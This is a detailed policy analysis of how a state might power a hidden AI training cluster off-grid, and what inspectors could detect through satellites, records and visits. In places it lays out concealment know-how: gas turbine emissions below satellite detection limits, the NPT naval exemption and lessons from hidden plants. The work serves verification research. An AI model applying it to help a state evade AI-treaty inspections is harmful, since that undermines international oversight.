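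The plant has generated almost 1.4 billion kilowatt-hours since 2020, according to RusCable.Ru's *Машиностроители «Росатома» создали комплект ключевого оборудования для новой плавучей АЭС* (2026). It entered commercial operation in May 2020, so its capacity factor works out at about 36%. Pevek's small demand probably explains much of this, so the figure is weak evidence of how reliably the reactors could run a cluster.

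Russia is building a series of larger plants, each with two RITM-200 reactors adapted from those in its newest icebreakers. World Nuclear News' *Second reactor manufactured for floating nuclear plant* (2026) reports that the factory completed four reactors of this family in less than a year and has five more in production. The hulls have been harder to obtain. Russian shipyards could not build the first two on time, so Rosatom, the state nuclear company, ordered them from Wison in China.

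The first four plants will serve a copper mine that needs about 300 MW. Three will supply the power, and the fourth will cover for them during refueling and maintenance. On December 1, 2026, Rosatom's chief executive announced a separate state order for a mobile floating fleet of 420 MW in four units, plus one spare. He did not say where it would go, according to Interfax's *"Росатом" планирует построить мобильный энергофлот на 420 МВт*.

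### American test reactors

Seven new American microreactor designs went critical in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, which can happen while it produces almost no heat. These were physics tests, and none has yet shown that its design can deliver power for months.

The companies built the test reactors quickly, and Aalo Atomics took about ten months from breaking ground to criticality. A military aircraft carried Valar Atomics' reactor to Utah (photograph in World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026). Antares' test reactor went critical in June, and the company plans to run its next one at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

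The US Army wants more than 20 microreactors on its bases and has signed contracts worth up to $2.2 billion with five companies. An executive order requires at least one to be running by September 30, 2028. MeriTalk's *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites for Janus Program* quotes Jeff Waksman, the Army official in charge, as saying that the five companies "definitely will not" all meet that date. A separate military prototype, Project Pele, will produce up to 5 MW. When the Pentagon chose the builder, it expected delivery in 2024, but construction is now due to finish in 2027.

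*The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) lists small-reactor deals by Meta, Amazon and Google, which all expect power in the 2030s.

A state starting from nothing in late 2026 would therefore need about five years to build a reactor like Linglong One. As with a new dam, the chips could wear out before it supplied any power.

### What the power would cost

The best public cost figures come from Canada's Darlington project, where Ontario Power Generation is building the first of four BWRX-300s. Joule Post (2026), an energy news site, converts them to $130 to $190 per MWh before subsidies. The first unit costs C$25,667 per kilowatt, 47% more than the four-unit average of about C$17,500 (US$12,500), because it includes C$1.6 billion of shared infrastructure. A covert project would build only one or two reactors, so its cost per kilowatt would be closer to the first unit's.

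China builds reactors more cheaply. UDN's *中國大陸年底前 將啟動全球首座陸上SMR並達成商轉* reports that Linglong One's cost is not public, but cites an estimate by Carnegie China, a research center, that it cost twice as much per kilowatt as a large reactor. Its electricity costs 50% more. Large Chinese reactors cost roughly $2,500 per kilowatt, so Linglong One would have cost about $5,000 per kilowatt.

One reactor of this size could power the reference cluster except during refueling and repairs. If those took 15 days a year, leaving 67,000 H100s idle for that time would waste about $31 million of computing, at the chip price used for the hydropower estimates. Backup diesels would be slightly cheaper, at about $25 million a year including fuel.

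The calculation for a 125 MW reactor at Chinese prices, with a steady 100 MW load, is:

- **Reactor:** 125,000 kW × $5,000 is $625 million. At 8% over 20 years, that costs $73 per MWh.
- **Staff, maintenance and uranium:** about $29 per MWh, an assumption based on large reactors.
- **Backup diesels:** 120 MW of sets at $1,200 per kilowatt add $17, and their fuel adds $11.

| Plant for a 100 MW load | Cost per MWh over 20 years | Cost per MWh over 5 years |
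|---|---|---|
| Reactor at Chinese prices, with diesel backup | $130 | $260 |
| Reactor at Darlington's average price, with diesel backup | $240 | $530 |
| Diesel sets alone, fuel at $4 a gallon | $315 | $343 |
| Gas engines, gas at $3.50 | $66 | $106 |

Nearly all of a reactor's cost is capital, so a short project raises the cost of its power more than that of the other sources. If a state wrote off a reactor at Darlington's price over five years, nuclear power would cost it more than diesel. These figures also leave out the batteries or software that the site would need to protect its steam turbine from swings in the training load.

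The price of microreactors is much less certain. "The reality is, nobody knows what these microreactors are going to cost," Waksman told reporters, according to Federal News Network's *Army awards $2.2B in contracts for nuclear microreactors* (2026). The Army's contracts average up to $110 million for each of 20 reactors, and Waksman expects private investors to put in most of the money. At $110 million, a 5 MW reactor would cost $22,000 per kilowatt before counting the private money.

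### A few tonnes of fuel a year

A modern reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity and gets roughly 45,000 megawatt-days of heat from a tonne of uranium. For the reference cluster:

*100 MW ÷ 0.33 × 365 days ÷ 45,000 megawatt-days per tonne = 2.5 tonnes a year*

A small core wastes more neutrons than a large one, so it might need three or four tonnes of uranium a year. The diesel plant in the earlier estimate burns 168,000 gallons a day, or about 540 tonnes, which adds up to nearly 200,000 tonnes a year. A ten-year supply of uranium would fit on a few trucks, though the fuel assemblies need protective packaging.

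The harder problem is obtaining enriched fuel. Making 2.5 tonnes at just under 5% takes about 25 tonnes of natural uranium and roughly 19,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. That much enrichment is well under 1% of China's annual capacity, so China could divert the fuel for one reactor from its ordinary production. A country with no enrichment plant would have to import the fuel, and suppliers generally require international inspections.

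HALEU is scarcer. Portfolio's *Történelmi trónfosztás készülődik az atomenergiában* (2026) describes Russia as the main international supplier. In 2025 the only American plant making it was producing about 0.9 tonnes a year. Long refueling intervals make the shortage worse, because the operator must load years of fuel at the start. If HALEU yields 100,000 megawatt-days per tonne, 100 MW of microreactors designed to run for eight years would need about nine tonnes before they started. The American plant would need about ten years to make that much at its 2025 rate.

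Some microreactors do not need HALEU. The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* reports that Last Energy's design uses standard low-enriched fuel and that the company wants to place clusters of these reactors near AI data centers. Five could supply 100 MW, but the operator would install eight under the reliability rule used for the gas estimates.

### Could a state use its submarines?

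A state that already has naval reactors could skip much of the design work, but it would have to turn them into power stations. A submarine's steam mostly drives its propeller, and its generators normally make only a few megawatts. To get 30 MW of electricity from a Virginia-class boat, engineers would have to connect the propulsion turbines to a new generator or pipe the steam to a turbine generator on shore. Industrial plants already use steam turbines of that size.

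Four such reactors could power the reference cluster, but the site would need six under the same reliability rule. Six submarines would be about an eighth of the United States' roughly 50 attack submarines. China has fewer than 20 nuclear submarines of all kinds by most counts, so six would be about a third of its fleet or more. A Ford-class aircraft carrier has about 100 MW of generators installed and could nearly power the cluster alone, but it would be a very expensive power plant.

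The closest precedent for the conversion is a pair of retired submarines, *La Jolla* and *San Francisco*, that the US Navy turned into moored training ships. Their reactors run at a pier in Charleston, South Carolina, to train sailors. Each conversion took four to five years in the shipyard, even though the ships do not supply power to land. A government in a hurry might do it faster, but the work would compete with submarine repairs for docks and workers.

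The fuel would probably outlast the useful life of the chips. Submarines spend most of their time well below full power. If a boat averages a fifth of its maximum, a core built for 33 years could run at full power for between six and seven years.

The crews would be harder to replace. Perhaps 50 of a submarine's roughly 130 crew run the propulsion plant, so six plants would need around 300 trained operators, plus relief crews. American operators train for more than a year. The operators would at least have security clearances and experience of keeping secrets.

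Building new reactors to a naval design makes more sense than dismantling a fleet. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, grew out of a canceled aircraft carrier reactor. It produced 60 MW and took a little over three years to build, from 1954 to 1957. Russia is now building power reactors based on its icebreaker reactors, and two of them would power the reference cluster. Russia is therefore best placed to act on Scher and Thiergart's suggestion, but it has few advanced AI chips to run. The United States has the chips and a large nuclear navy, but its cheap gas gives it less reason to use reactors.

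### Reactors under rock and ice

The Soviet Union built three reactors inside a mountain at a secret Siberian city near Krasnoyarsk, now called Zheleznogorsk. Tens of thousands of prisoners and soldiers dug the tunnels under about 200 meters of rock. The reactors started up in 1958, 1961 and 1964 and made plutonium for weapons. The last one also supplied heat and electricity to the city of about 90,000 people until it closed in 2010. Sister reactors at another Siberian site were each rated at about 100 MW of electricity, so a plant on the scale of the reference cluster can run underground for decades.

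Although the site was inside a mountain, American intelligence appears to have identified it as a probable plutonium site by the early 1960s, within a few years of the first reactor's start. The Soviet public knew much less, and the city did not appear on ordinary maps until the 1990s.

China tried to build a similar plant, Project 816, near Chongqing. Some 60,000 soldiers worked on it from 1967, and the government canceled it in 1984 before any reactor ran. China declassified the site in 2002, and it is unclear how much foreign intelligence agencies knew before then. Project 816 may therefore be better evidence that such a plant can be hidden, but its builders never had to hide a working reactor.

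The US Army put a much smaller reactor under the ice of northwest Greenland. Camp Century housed up to 200 people in covered trenches, and its reactor produced about 1.5 MW of electricity. The Army shipped the reactor in sections, assembled it in under three months and ran it from October 1960 to July 1963. At the diesel consumption rate given earlier, a year at full power would have saved about 920,000 gallons of fuel that the Army would otherwise have had to haul across the ice.

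Outsiders knew about the Camp Century reactor from the beginning, because the Army invited journalists and made a film about it. The government hid the camp's purpose, which was to test Project Iceworm, a plan to move up to 600 nuclear missiles around tunnels in the ice. The Army gave up because the ice deformed the tunnels too quickly, and the plan became public only in 1997. A state that admitted to a reactor but lied about the cluster beside it would be following Camp Century's example more closely than Zheleznogorsk's.

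More recently, Los Alamos National Laboratory took its ZiaCore microreactor critical in April and May 2026 and did not announce it until July 30. This is weak evidence that reactors are easy to hide, because the test took place at an existing nuclear site in Nevada. A 100 MW plant would also have to release about 200 MW of waste heat, which satellites could look for.

### A second treaty and a second set of inspectors

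Almost every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. It must report its fuel and the design of any new reactor. Under the current rules, it should report the design as soon as it decides to build.

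A country such as Japan or Saudi Arabia that hid a reactor to power a covert cluster would therefore break the NPT's inspection rules as well as the AI agreement. More than 140 states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets the agency visit undeclared places and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Other governments would have good reason to suspect a weapons program, since a hidden reactor can also make plutonium.

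Syria tried to build an undeclared reactor and failed. It began construction in its eastern desert around 2001, apparently with North Korean help. Israel identified the reactor by early 2007 and bombed it that September, before it had started operating. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

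Negotiators wrote an exemption into the rules for military uses other than weapons, mainly with submarines in mind. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw fuel from inspection while the fuel powers a naval reactor. The state must first tell the IAEA, agree on arrangements with it, and promise not to use the material for weapons. No state has used the exemption, although Australia and Brazil have discussed arrangements with the agency for their planned submarines.

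The wording does not limit the exemption to ships, so a government might try to claim it for a reactor at a military data center. The exemption would keep inspectors away from the reactor but would not keep it secret, because the IAEA would still know that the fuel existed and roughly how much there was. Floating plants raise another difficulty. Digges notes that it is unsettled which country is responsible for safeguards when a plant moves.

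The NPT constrains the five recognized nuclear-weapon states much less. Each has a voluntary agreement with the IAEA under which it chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection and can leave out military reactors entirely. China or the United States, the two countries with the most AI chips, could therefore build an undeclared reactor for a cluster without breaking the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

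Even a country under full IAEA inspection could declare its reactor and hide only the training cluster it powers. IAEA inspectors check that nobody has diverted the uranium or plutonium, and they have no duty to find out who uses the electricity. Inspectors for the AI agreement would have to do that, and they could start with the IAEA's list of declared reactors and ask where each one's power goes.

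## What would each power source reveal to inspectors?

Researchers disagree about whether leaving the grid would help a cheating state. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that off-grid generation easily defeats power monitoring at any scale, and that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators may make private plants normal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks data centers that use a whole power station's worth of electricity are hard to hide, which is partly why it expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips.

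Koopmanschap and Barten are right about electricity records, and private plants are multiplying, so new generators beside windowless buildings are becoming common. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that US gas capacity in development to power data centers directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 GW. That would be more than 1,200 plants of 150 MW, the size the reference cluster might need. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* counts scores of private plants proposed or under construction.

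The best argument against leaving the grid to hide a cluster is that it removes records foreign inspectors might never have seen and adds a power plant they can photograph. Foreign inspectors need a state's cooperation to read its utility records, but not to take satellite photographs. The cluster also turns its electricity into heat, and a generator that burns fuel adds more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that large AI sites generally have distinctive thermal signatures. (A signature is any physical or commercial trace that lets outsiders notice a facility.)

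The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim covers only electricity records, and they also think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal. The AI Futures Project is thinking of data centers the size of small cities, which use several times as much power as the 100 MW reference cluster. What a power plant for the reference cluster would reveal depends on the type of generator.

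### How much heat would the site give off?

When the generator stands beside the cluster, nearly all the energy in the fuel ends up as heat on the site:

*Heat on site = site load ÷ generator efficiency*

A simple-cycle gas turbine with an efficiency of 36% burns 278 MW of fuel to produce 100 MW of electricity. The turbines give off 178 MW as waste heat and the cluster gives off the other 100 MW, so the site releases nearly three times as much heat as it would on grid power. The table shows the same calculation for the other generators, using the efficiencies from the cost estimates.

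| Power source | Efficiency | Waste heat from the generators | Total heat | Where the waste heat goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | – | None on site | 100 MW | – |
| Simple-cycle gas turbines | 36% | 178 MW | 278 MW | Exhaust at about 500°C |
| Gas engines | 40% | 152 MW | 252 MW | Hot exhaust and radiators |
| Fuel cells | 52% | 91 MW | 191 MW | Warm exhaust |
| Diesel sets | 35% | 182 MW | 282 MW | Hot exhaust and radiators |
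| Hydropower | 90% | 11 MW | 111 MW | The river |
| Nuclear reactor | 33% | 200 MW | 300 MW | Cooling water or cooling towers |

A reactor gives off the most heat, but at a low temperature. If it used river water for cooling, it could warm nearly five cubic meters of water a second by 10°C. A hydropower station loses about a tenth of the water's energy, which would warm the river in the earlier 100-meter example by 0.02°C, too little for a satellite to detect.

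Gas turbines are the easiest to spot in a thermal image, if it is sharp enough, because their heat leaves through a few stacks at a very high temperature. Landsat's free thermal images have pixels 100 meters across, so a stack a few meters wide blends into the ground around it. The British company SatVu launched a satellite with 3.5-meter thermal pixels in 2023, but the satellite failed within about six months. Military satellites may do better, but governments don't publish how sharp their images are.

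Thermal cameras on aircraft have produced the clearest results, as at xAI's two sites, but foreign aircraft would need permission to enter the airspace.

### What satellites can see in the exhaust

Burning fuel at high temperature makes some of the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs blue light, so a satellite can measure it in reflected sunlight. It lasts only hours in the air, so a plume stands out near its source.

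Carbon dioxide is much harder to use for detection, because it lasts for centuries and is already everywhere in the atmosphere. The reference cluster's turbines would emit about 440,000 tonnes of it a year. Most published satellite measurements of single power stations are of coal plants that emit several million tonnes a year.

Qiang and colleagues studied nitrogen dioxide around xAI's turbines in Southaven. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans North America hourly during daylight, and compared 2026 with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. To remove regional changes, they took readings within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted readings from 10 to 20 km away. From April to July 2026, this local excess rose by 1.1 × 10^15 molecules per square centimeter, an increase equal to about half the previous average over the site.

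A second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, showed a similar result. The increase at Southaven was the most anomalous among 656 urban locations in the United States, scoring 4.63 on a measure that accounts for each location's usual variation. No other location scored above 1.82. The increase grew as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind of them. For the two nearest power stations to account for the increase, they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they reported.

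The most useful result for an inspector came from a search of the contiguous United States that assumed nothing about where the sources were. Southaven ranked first or second in all 52 versions of the search, and whenever it ranked second, a wildfire in Colorado ranked first.

Southaven was easy to detect, however, because its turbines emit more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas, according to WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville. Qiang and colleagues found that the signal stayed small until the plant passed about 700 MW of installed capacity, which is more than Colossus 1 had. University of Tennessee researchers analyzed satellite data for TIME in 2025 and found that average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis had risen by only 3% since June 2024. Peak levels beside the site had risen by 79%, but a few still days can produce a high peak, so the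 average is the better guide to what a distant inspector could detect.

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, also estimated how much NOx the plant emitted. They averaged two weeks of TEMPO images at a time, rotating each image so that the wind always blew the same way and the faint plumes lined up. They then subtracted the pollution present before the turbines. They tested the method on seven power plants with monitors in their stacks, found that its estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78, and corrected for that.

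The plume was first detected in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Emissions averaged 870 kg an hour after February 2026. The same method would not detect the 47 kg an hour that xAI's permit allows for its permanent 1.2 GW plant, which will have catalysts to remove most of the nitrogen oxides.

The two studies' emissions estimates differ by a factor of four. Qiang and colleagues calculated an average of 216 kg an hour from April to July, using the list of turbines, how much each one ran and how much each model emits. Their figures imply that the turbines without catalysts were producing about 460 MW. To emit the other study's 870 kg an hour at that output, those turbines would have had to release about 1.9 grams per kilowatt-hour, five times what stack tests found for similar turbines elsewhere. Gas deliveries to the site, combined with stack-test results, also support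 the lower figure. It is probably closer to the truth, although the turbines may pollute more at Southaven than in tests.

The reference cluster's turbine emissions would fall below the detection limit on either estimate. At the rate Gauld and colleagues infer for turbines without catalysts, 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would be 93 kg an hour, about a sixth of the level at which the plume first appeared. At Qiang and colleagues' rate of 0.46 grams, they would be 46 kg an hour. If the satellite estimate is four times too high, the plume first appeared at about 130 kg an hour, still nearly three times the 46 kg. A 500 MW site without catalysts would be near or above the limit.

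| Plant for a 100 MW load | Nitrogen oxides per hour | Would TEMPO detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel sets without catalysts | About 600 kg | Probably |
| Gas turbines without catalysts | 46–93 kg | Probably not |
| Gas turbines with catalysts | 4 kg | No |
| Fuel cells, hydropower or a reactor | Close to none | No |

Diesel is the exception. The US limit for large standby generators is 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined per kilowatt-hour, so 100 MW of them could emit as much nitrogen oxide as Southaven did when its plume first appeared. Some diesel generators have catalysts and would emit far less.

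TEMPO covers only North America. A South Korean instrument, GEMS, observes much of Asia hourly, but its pixels are several times larger. TROPOMI covers the whole world, but only once a day. A 100 MW gas plant in China would therefore be harder to detect this way than one in Mississippi, and the lack of a satellite detection would be weak evidence that no plant existed.

### Stacks, pipes, trucks and noise

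Ordinary satellite photographs can show much smaller plants. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, when each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, exhaust stacks look like circles with square air filters beside them, and the turbines usually stand in rows facing the same way. An image of Colossus 1 from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, three fewer than its permit allowed. Diesel generators are harder to identify because they look like rows of pale shipping containers.

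Cooling equipment gives a rough check on the power a site uses. Epoch AI counts the chillers and cooling towers in an image and estimates how much heat they can remove. For Colossus 1, this gave 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. An inspector who found 100 MW of turbines beside 100 MW of cooling equipment would have good reason to ask what was in the building.

Fuel leaves traces beyond the site. A diesel plant needs about 20 tankers a day, but if each took an hour to unload, a single photograph would show only one or two. The tank that holds a month's diesel is easier to see. At 150 feet across, it would span four or five pixels even in the European Space Agency's free Sentinel-2 images, which have 10-meter pixels.

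A gas plant needs a pipeline, and pipeline companies meter what they deliver. Qiang and colleagues checked their account of Southaven against gas transportation contracts filed with US regulators, and found that contracted capacity at the site's delivery point rose in May 2026, the month the plant reached 1.5 GW. A cluster that leaves the electricity grid can therefore still show up in a gas company's records. China uses roughly 40 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so the reference cluster's 22 million would be too small to notice in the national total. It would be obvious in the records for a single delivery point, if the state let inspectors read them.

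Satellites can occasionally detect a gas line by its leaks. *Satellites Catch a 3.4-Mile Methane Cloud Over the Gas Line* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a fault at a compressor station feeding the Southaven plant released about 219 tonnes of methane in 20 minutes on October 5, about as much gas as the reference cluster uses in half a day. Such accidents are rare, and a plume from a compressor station does not show who uses the gas.

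Noise does not travel nearly as far as light, so foreign inspectors would need sensors near the site and would have to know where to put them. Koopmanschap and Barten classify sound and ground vibration as ways to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, though they expect vibration to be especially useful for underground sites.

| Power source | What a foreign state could see from orbit | What it could learn only from records or a visit |
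|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines and engines | Stacks, air filters, pipeline construction | Gas deliveries, service contracts |
| Diesel sets | Rows of containers, large tanks, probably a nitrogen dioxide plume | Fuel purchases, oil and parts |
| Fuel cells | Rows of cabinets, pipeline construction | Gas deliveries, replacement stacks |
| Hydropower | The dam, reservoir level, power lines | Who buys the output |
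| Reactor | Years of construction, cooling water or towers | Fuel, operators, nuclear safeguards reports |

A hydropower station gives off almost no heat or exhaust, so the main evidence is a drop in the electricity its usual customers receive.

### Two secret programs and their electricity

Intelligence agencies have searched for secret plants through their electricity before, with mixed results. In 1958 the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* published a photograph of the control room for the power grid in the Urals. Charles Reeves, an engineer at the utility Boston Edison, worked with the CIA to decipher the panels. He reconstructed much of the grid and estimated how much power went to the region's secret nuclear plants, including a uranium enrichment plant near Sverdlovsk. Photographs from U-2 spy planes later largely confirmed his layout. The method worked because the plants took their power from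 the public grid, whose control panels would not have shown an off-grid cluster.

Western analysts failed to recognize a uranium enrichment plant that Iraq was building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The plant used large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve, so operators can collect it separately. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Manhattan Project and then abandoned the method, largely because it used so much electricity. Iraq planned 90 separators at Tarmiya, supplied by a substation of about 150 MW, enough to run the reference cluster with a third of its capacity to spare.

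Satellite images from before the 1991 Gulf War showed large industrial buildings at Tarmiya, but analysts did not recognize a nuclear plant because they were looking for the features of plants they knew. The buildings had no security fence of their own, since they stood inside a wider military zone. The substation was several kilometers away and fed the site underground, so the images showed no heavy power lines running to the site. Analysts also expected Iraq to use centrifuges, not to revive a method from the 1940s.

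Tarmiya is a warning against relying on power lines to find hidden sites, but it is weaker evidence about training clusters. Only eight of its separators had run before the war, so the plant had used a small part of its power supply and given off little heat. A cluster would draw its full load from the first weeks of training. Tarmiya also had no generators, so there were no stacks to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers it unlikely that any large data center today is powered through buried transmission lines.

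### How many false alarms?

Power plants are easy to find. The World Resources Institute's global database, last updated in 2021, lists about 35,000, including roughly 4,000 that burn gas and 2,300 that burn oil. The database leaves out many private plants at factories, mines and oil fields, which a covert plant would most resemble.

Suppose one of 4,000 gas plants powers a covert cluster, and a screening method flags 95% of covert plants and 2% of ordinary ones. It would raise about 80 false alarms, and each flagged plant would have only about a 1% chance of powering the cluster. If inspectors then checked the flagged plants with an equally accurate second method whose errors were independent of the first's, they would expect fewer than two false alarms to remain, and a plant flagged by both methods would have about a 36% chance of powering the cluster.

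Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining photographs with power records because the two fail for different reasons. An off-grid site has no grid power records. Inspectors could use gas records instead, but a second image of the same stacks would be a poor substitute because it would tend to produce the same mistake as the first.

Several facts about a plant can shorten the list:

- **Where the power goes.** A public power station has transmission lines leaving it. A private one normally stands beside a refinery, mine or mill, which takes in raw materials and ships products.
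- **When it runs.** A utility's simple-cycle turbines run mostly when demand peaks, so they are cold on most nights. Turbines that power a cluster are hot in every thermal image.
- **How much cooling there is.** A 10 MW computing site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters and needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, according to the survey data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.
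- **When it appeared.** Satellite archives go back decades, so inspectors can set aside plants that have not changed since before AI chips became valuable.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs much better for following construction at a known site than for finding new data centers. Cost is part of the problem for private groups. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so photographing all of China once would cost at least $144 million. Photographing only the land within 5 km of China's roughly 125,000 km of long-distance gas pipelines would cover about 13% of the country and cost $19 million. A government with its own satellites would care less about the price, but it would still need people or software to examine the images.

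Software already does well at recognizing large data centers that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that their 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis.

Even a program that recognized every data center would have to distinguish AI clusters from other computing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, close to the size of the reference cluster. An agreement that required every large data center to register, whatever it computed, would remove most false alarms because inspectors could concentrate on unregistered sites.

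The growth of private power plants would also matter less under such a rule. If all 189 GW of planned gas plants served registered sites, inspectors would know what each one was for. Other private plants would make a covert plant harder to find mainly if the register was incomplete, or if the state had built the covert plant for a factory and later changed its use.

### What a visit adds

Remote monitoring, which treaties call "national technical means", can show that a plant exists and is running, but rarely what its electricity is used for. An on-site inspector can follow the cables from the generators to the building they supply. If that building is supposed to be a mill, its output and deliveries should match the power it uses. Inspectors who find AI chips can count them and install cameras, as Scher and Thiergart propose for declared data centers.

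Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well, because both have strong precedents. People who deliver fuel or service engines may know a plant exists without knowing its purpose, so inspectors could use even a limited account from one of them to decide which flagged plants to visit.

Inspectors can depend heavily on such help, as they did at Tarmiya. International inspectors first entered the site in May 1991, after the Gulf War, and found heavy electrical equipment, but they could not immediately tell what the plant had done. They learned this from a defector's account and photographs of the magnets. In late June, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah where they had tried to see equipment. The inspectors photographed trucks leaving with the magnets while soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program in July.

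Those inspectors had the backing of a UN Security Council resolution against a country that had just lost a war. An AI agreement between powerful states would have to give inspectors a right to visit suspicious undeclared sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. No member has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, partly because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing. Governments under an AI agreement would have the same reason to hesitate if dozens of plants were flagged and each had a 1% chance of powering a hidden cluster.

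## How much would private power add to the cost of cheating?

Taking its cluster off the grid would cost a state money as well as increase its risk of exposure. The table compares the options for the 100 MW reference cluster, which uses 876,000 MWh a year, if the state decides to build in late 2026. The yearly bill spreads the price of the plant over five years, about as long as AI chips last in heavy use. The baseline is the average US industrial price for grid power, about $86 per MWh according to *The marathon* (2026), a study of private power for data centers by the bank research group RaboResearch.

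| Power source | Cost per MWh over 20 years | Cost per MWh over 5 years | Yearly bill over 5 years | Earliest start | Fuel moved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grid | $86 | $86 | $75 million | 2029 | None |
| Gas engines, gas at $3.50 | $66 | $106 | $93 million | 2027 | 20 million cubic feet |
| Gas engines, gas at $27 | $268 | $308 | $270 million | 2027 | 20 million cubic feet |
| Diesel sets, fuel at $4 a gallon | $315 | $343 | $300 million | 2027 | 168,000 gallons |
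| Existing dam | $60 or more | $60 or more | $53 million or more | 2027 | None |
| New dam | $67 | $149 | $131 million | 2031 | None |
| Reactor at Chinese prices | $130 | $260 | $228 million | Late 2031 | About 10 kg of uranium |
| Reactor at Darlington's price | $240 | $530 | $464 million | Late 2031 | About 10 kg of uranium |

The 2027 dates for gas and diesel assume that the state already has the machines or can rent them. New gas engines take 12 to 24 months from order to operation, according to RaboResearch's *The sprint* (2026), and new diesel sets can take as long. The grid date comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that allows 30 months for a large US data center to start on grid power. A government that ran its own utility could probably do this faster.

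Batteries to smooth the training load would add about $10 to $21 per MWh over five years to any of the off-grid sources.

RaboResearch's own cost model gives $107 per MWh for gas engines after five years, almost the same as the $106 in the table. The model includes the rebuild that engines need about once a decade. The cost falls to the $80s by year nine, rises again to about $100 when the rebuild is due, and never settles below $74. The 20-year figure of $66 leaves out the rebuilds, so it is probably too low.

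### What the cluster itself costs

Estimates for 2026 of the cost of an AI data center, including its chips, range from $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. The low figure is Bloomberg's, for a site near Abilene, reported in Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026). The high figure comes from a speech by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, covered in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Huang's figure includes land and power systems, and his company sells AI chips. The research firm Bernstein estimates $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chip, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026).

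Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of power that reaches the servers. If cooling and other overhead add 14%, a 100 MW site runs 88 MW of servers and costs about $3.9 billion, so $4 billion is a fair round figure for the reference cluster. Spread over five years at 8% interest, that comes to $1.0 billion a year.

Gas engines running on cheap gas would cost $18 million a year more than the grid, adding less than 2% to the cost of the whole project. A new dam would add 5%, a reactor at Chinese prices 14%, gas engines on imported gas 18%, diesel 21%, and a reactor at Darlington's price 36%.

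Electricity makes up a similar share of costs at commercial data centers. Epoch AI estimates that a grid-powered site costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of servers. Its assumptions about price and usage imply that electricity is about $0.6 million of that, or 7%. RaboResearch puts power at 10% to 15% of the total cost of ownership.

Hardware accounts for most of the cost even when electricity is expensive. *鸿海董事长* (董, 2026) quotes the chairman of Foxconn, which builds AI servers, as saying that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year. That is nearly $150 per MWh if the site draws a full gigawatt all year, well above the US grid price. Depreciation on the hardware is still six times the electricity bill.

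### Writing off the plant early

A covert project might last only a few years before the chips wear out or inspectors find them. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant serving a gigawatt of computing equipment would cost $5 billion, or $5 million per megawatt. A gas-engine plant is cheaper, at about $2.4 million per megawatt of load. The table spreads both costs over different lifetimes and excludes fuel and staff.

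| Years in use | $5 million plant, before interest | $5 million plant, at 8% interest | Gas engines, at 8% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $190 per MWh | $222 | $104 |
| 5 | $114 | $143 | $67 |
| 10 | $57 | $85 | $40 |
| 20 | $29 | $58 | $27 |

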